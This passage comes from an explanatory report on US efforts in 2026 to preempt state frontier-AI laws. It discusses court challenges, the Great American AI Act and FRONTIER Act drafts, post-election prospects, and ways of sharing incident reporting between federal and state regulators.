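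Colorado was the main target in court, where both xAI and the Justice Department challenged its 2024 AI Act. The act covered software that helps make decisions about people, such as whom to hire, not frontier models. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement based on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reported. The lawsuits may have helped persuade Colorado to weaken its law, but they did not establish what other states may do.

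In July, the Federal Trade Commission offered another route to preemption when it asked for comments on a draft policy statement. The draft claims that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Even if a court accepted this argument for laws that influence an AI system's answers, it would be hard to apply to SB 53, which requires developers to disclose their safety practices but does not dictate what their models answer.

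The task force does not appear to have sued over any of the three frontier laws by early December. If it did, it could argue that a state was unconstitutionally regulating interstate commerce. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court's ruling in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* rejected a challenge to California's ban on pork from cruelly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. California could reply that its frontier law, like its pork ban, treats businesses from every state the same way.

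### The proposals in Congress

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the legislative framework Trump had requested, a four-page set of recommendations that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It did not change any law. House Republican leaders hoped to attach preemption to children's online safety bills, according to a Washington Post newsletter cited in PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

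The draft Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4, addressed Thierer's objection by pairing preemption with federal duties, including safety plans and audits every six months. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. States would keep their general laws, their citizens' right to sue, and rules on how people distribute and use AI.

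Readers disagreed about what that clause would do. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said it could displace all three frontier laws, while Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported the view that it would not displace the laws in California and Illinois. Both readings are plausible. SB 53 requires a report when a company releases a model, which looks like a rule on distribution, but it also requires a plan for protecting unreleased models, which looks like a rule on development. A court might therefore have left only part of the law in force.

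In a June 16 letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states asked Congress to remove the clause. They included 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The lawmakers expected the technology industry to use the clause in court against other state laws. Doug Fiefia, the author of Utah's bill, signed the letter and later objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith.

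The Institute for Law & AI argued for amending the draft instead of dropping it because it wanted Congress to give due process to companies whose models officials restrict, which a state law could not do.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would replace the ban on laws about development with a ban on states imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. A state might still argue that a duty it created in 2025 is not "new" and so falls outside the clause.

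The bill would give the federal government much of the authority it lacked in 2026. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then for 90 days with a written finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing and go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model for that reason, so a repeat of the June letter to Anthropic on those grounds would be unlawful.

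Preempting state laws would be a large sacrifice if the federal system were slow to start. A new Commerce under secretary would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and the rules for auditors. Unless Congress delayed the preemption clause, developers might spend those months free of state duties and not yet fully subject to federal ones. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action after the bill went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it.

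### After the November election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. They will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would make the federal rules a minimum, known as "floor preemption". Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text by the end of the month.

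The election makes a broad ban on state AI laws unlikely in the next Congress, but it does not guarantee a federal minimum standard. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate (11 more than Democrats have) and up to 290 in the House (31 more). Trump wants a light national standard and many Democrats want a strict one, so Congress may well pass neither, which would leave the state laws in force.

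The outgoing Congress still had time to act before January 3. In November its members were trying to add chip export controls to the annual defence bill, but neither chamber appears to have passed an AI preemption clause by early December.

More state laws are likely. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments and won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. In Utah, Fiefia, a Republican, plans to reintroduce his bill, which failed in the state Senate, where he will now serve. Developers will mostly have to send the same documents to more offices if new laws copy the existing ones, but industry's complaint about a patchwork will become much stronger if each law adds its own kind of audit.

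### Ways to divide the work

The main drawback of Trahan's federal minimum is uncertainty about which state laws go further than the federal one. Suppose federal law requires a full incident report within 72 hours, while a state requires a two-line warning within 24 hours and a full report after 30 days. The state's rule would provide an earlier warning but a later full report. A developer might have to obey both laws for years while the courts decided which was more protective. Congress could avoid some of these disputes by letting states add any duty that a developer can meet without breaking the federal rule.

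SB 53 already contains a different solution. California's emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance whose incident-reporting rules are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. If a developer then tells the office that it intends to follow the federal text, California will treat the developer as having met the state's reporting duties. A developer that then fails to follow the text breaks California law. Even voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on a company that chose this option. New York's office can also approve federal alternatives for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*.

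This arrangement requires a suitable federal text but no new act of Congress. The voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued in October would qualify only if their reporting standards were as demanding as California's. The provision covers only incident reports, so developers would still have to give the state their frameworks and risk summaries. Because the federal text need not require developers to send California copies of their incident reports, the state could stop receiving them directly and would then depend on the federal government to pass on the important ones.

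Congress could instead preempt only state testing of models for dangerous capabilities. This would address the strongest part of the fragmentation argument, but it would change little at first because no state runs such tests. It would also be hard to define testing. An Illinois auditor who checks whether a company ran the tests it promised is probably not testing the model, but one who repeats a test to check the company's reported result probably is. And as long as the federal institute cannot require access to a model, Congress would be barring states from testing that no federal agency could insist on doing itself.

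Sharing incident reports would most directly reduce duplicate paperwork. A common system could send one form simultaneously to CISA, the federal institute and every state with a reporting law. In the hypothetical above, one report on Monday evening would meet all the deadlines. States would have to agree on the questions, though California's short list would be a reasonable start.

A break-in at a shared reporting system could expose every developer's unfixed weaknesses. To limit this risk, the system could send most recipients a brief notice and restrict the technical details to a few cleared officials. If a federal official had to approve reports before the states received them, an administration could hide an embarrassing incident by withholding the reports. Sending reports to federal and state recipients at the same time would prevent that.

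Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could sign up to receive reports and could sue developers for up to $1 million per violation per day, far more than under SB 53. They would be enforcing federal rules, so their states would not need experts to write their own. The June draft included a similar power but paused a state's lawsuit if the US Attorney General sued over the same violation (U.S. House of Representatives, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). A weak federal case could therefore delay a strong state one. State enforcement would also depend on the quality of the federal rules, so a Commerce official who weakened them would weaken enforcement in all 50 states.
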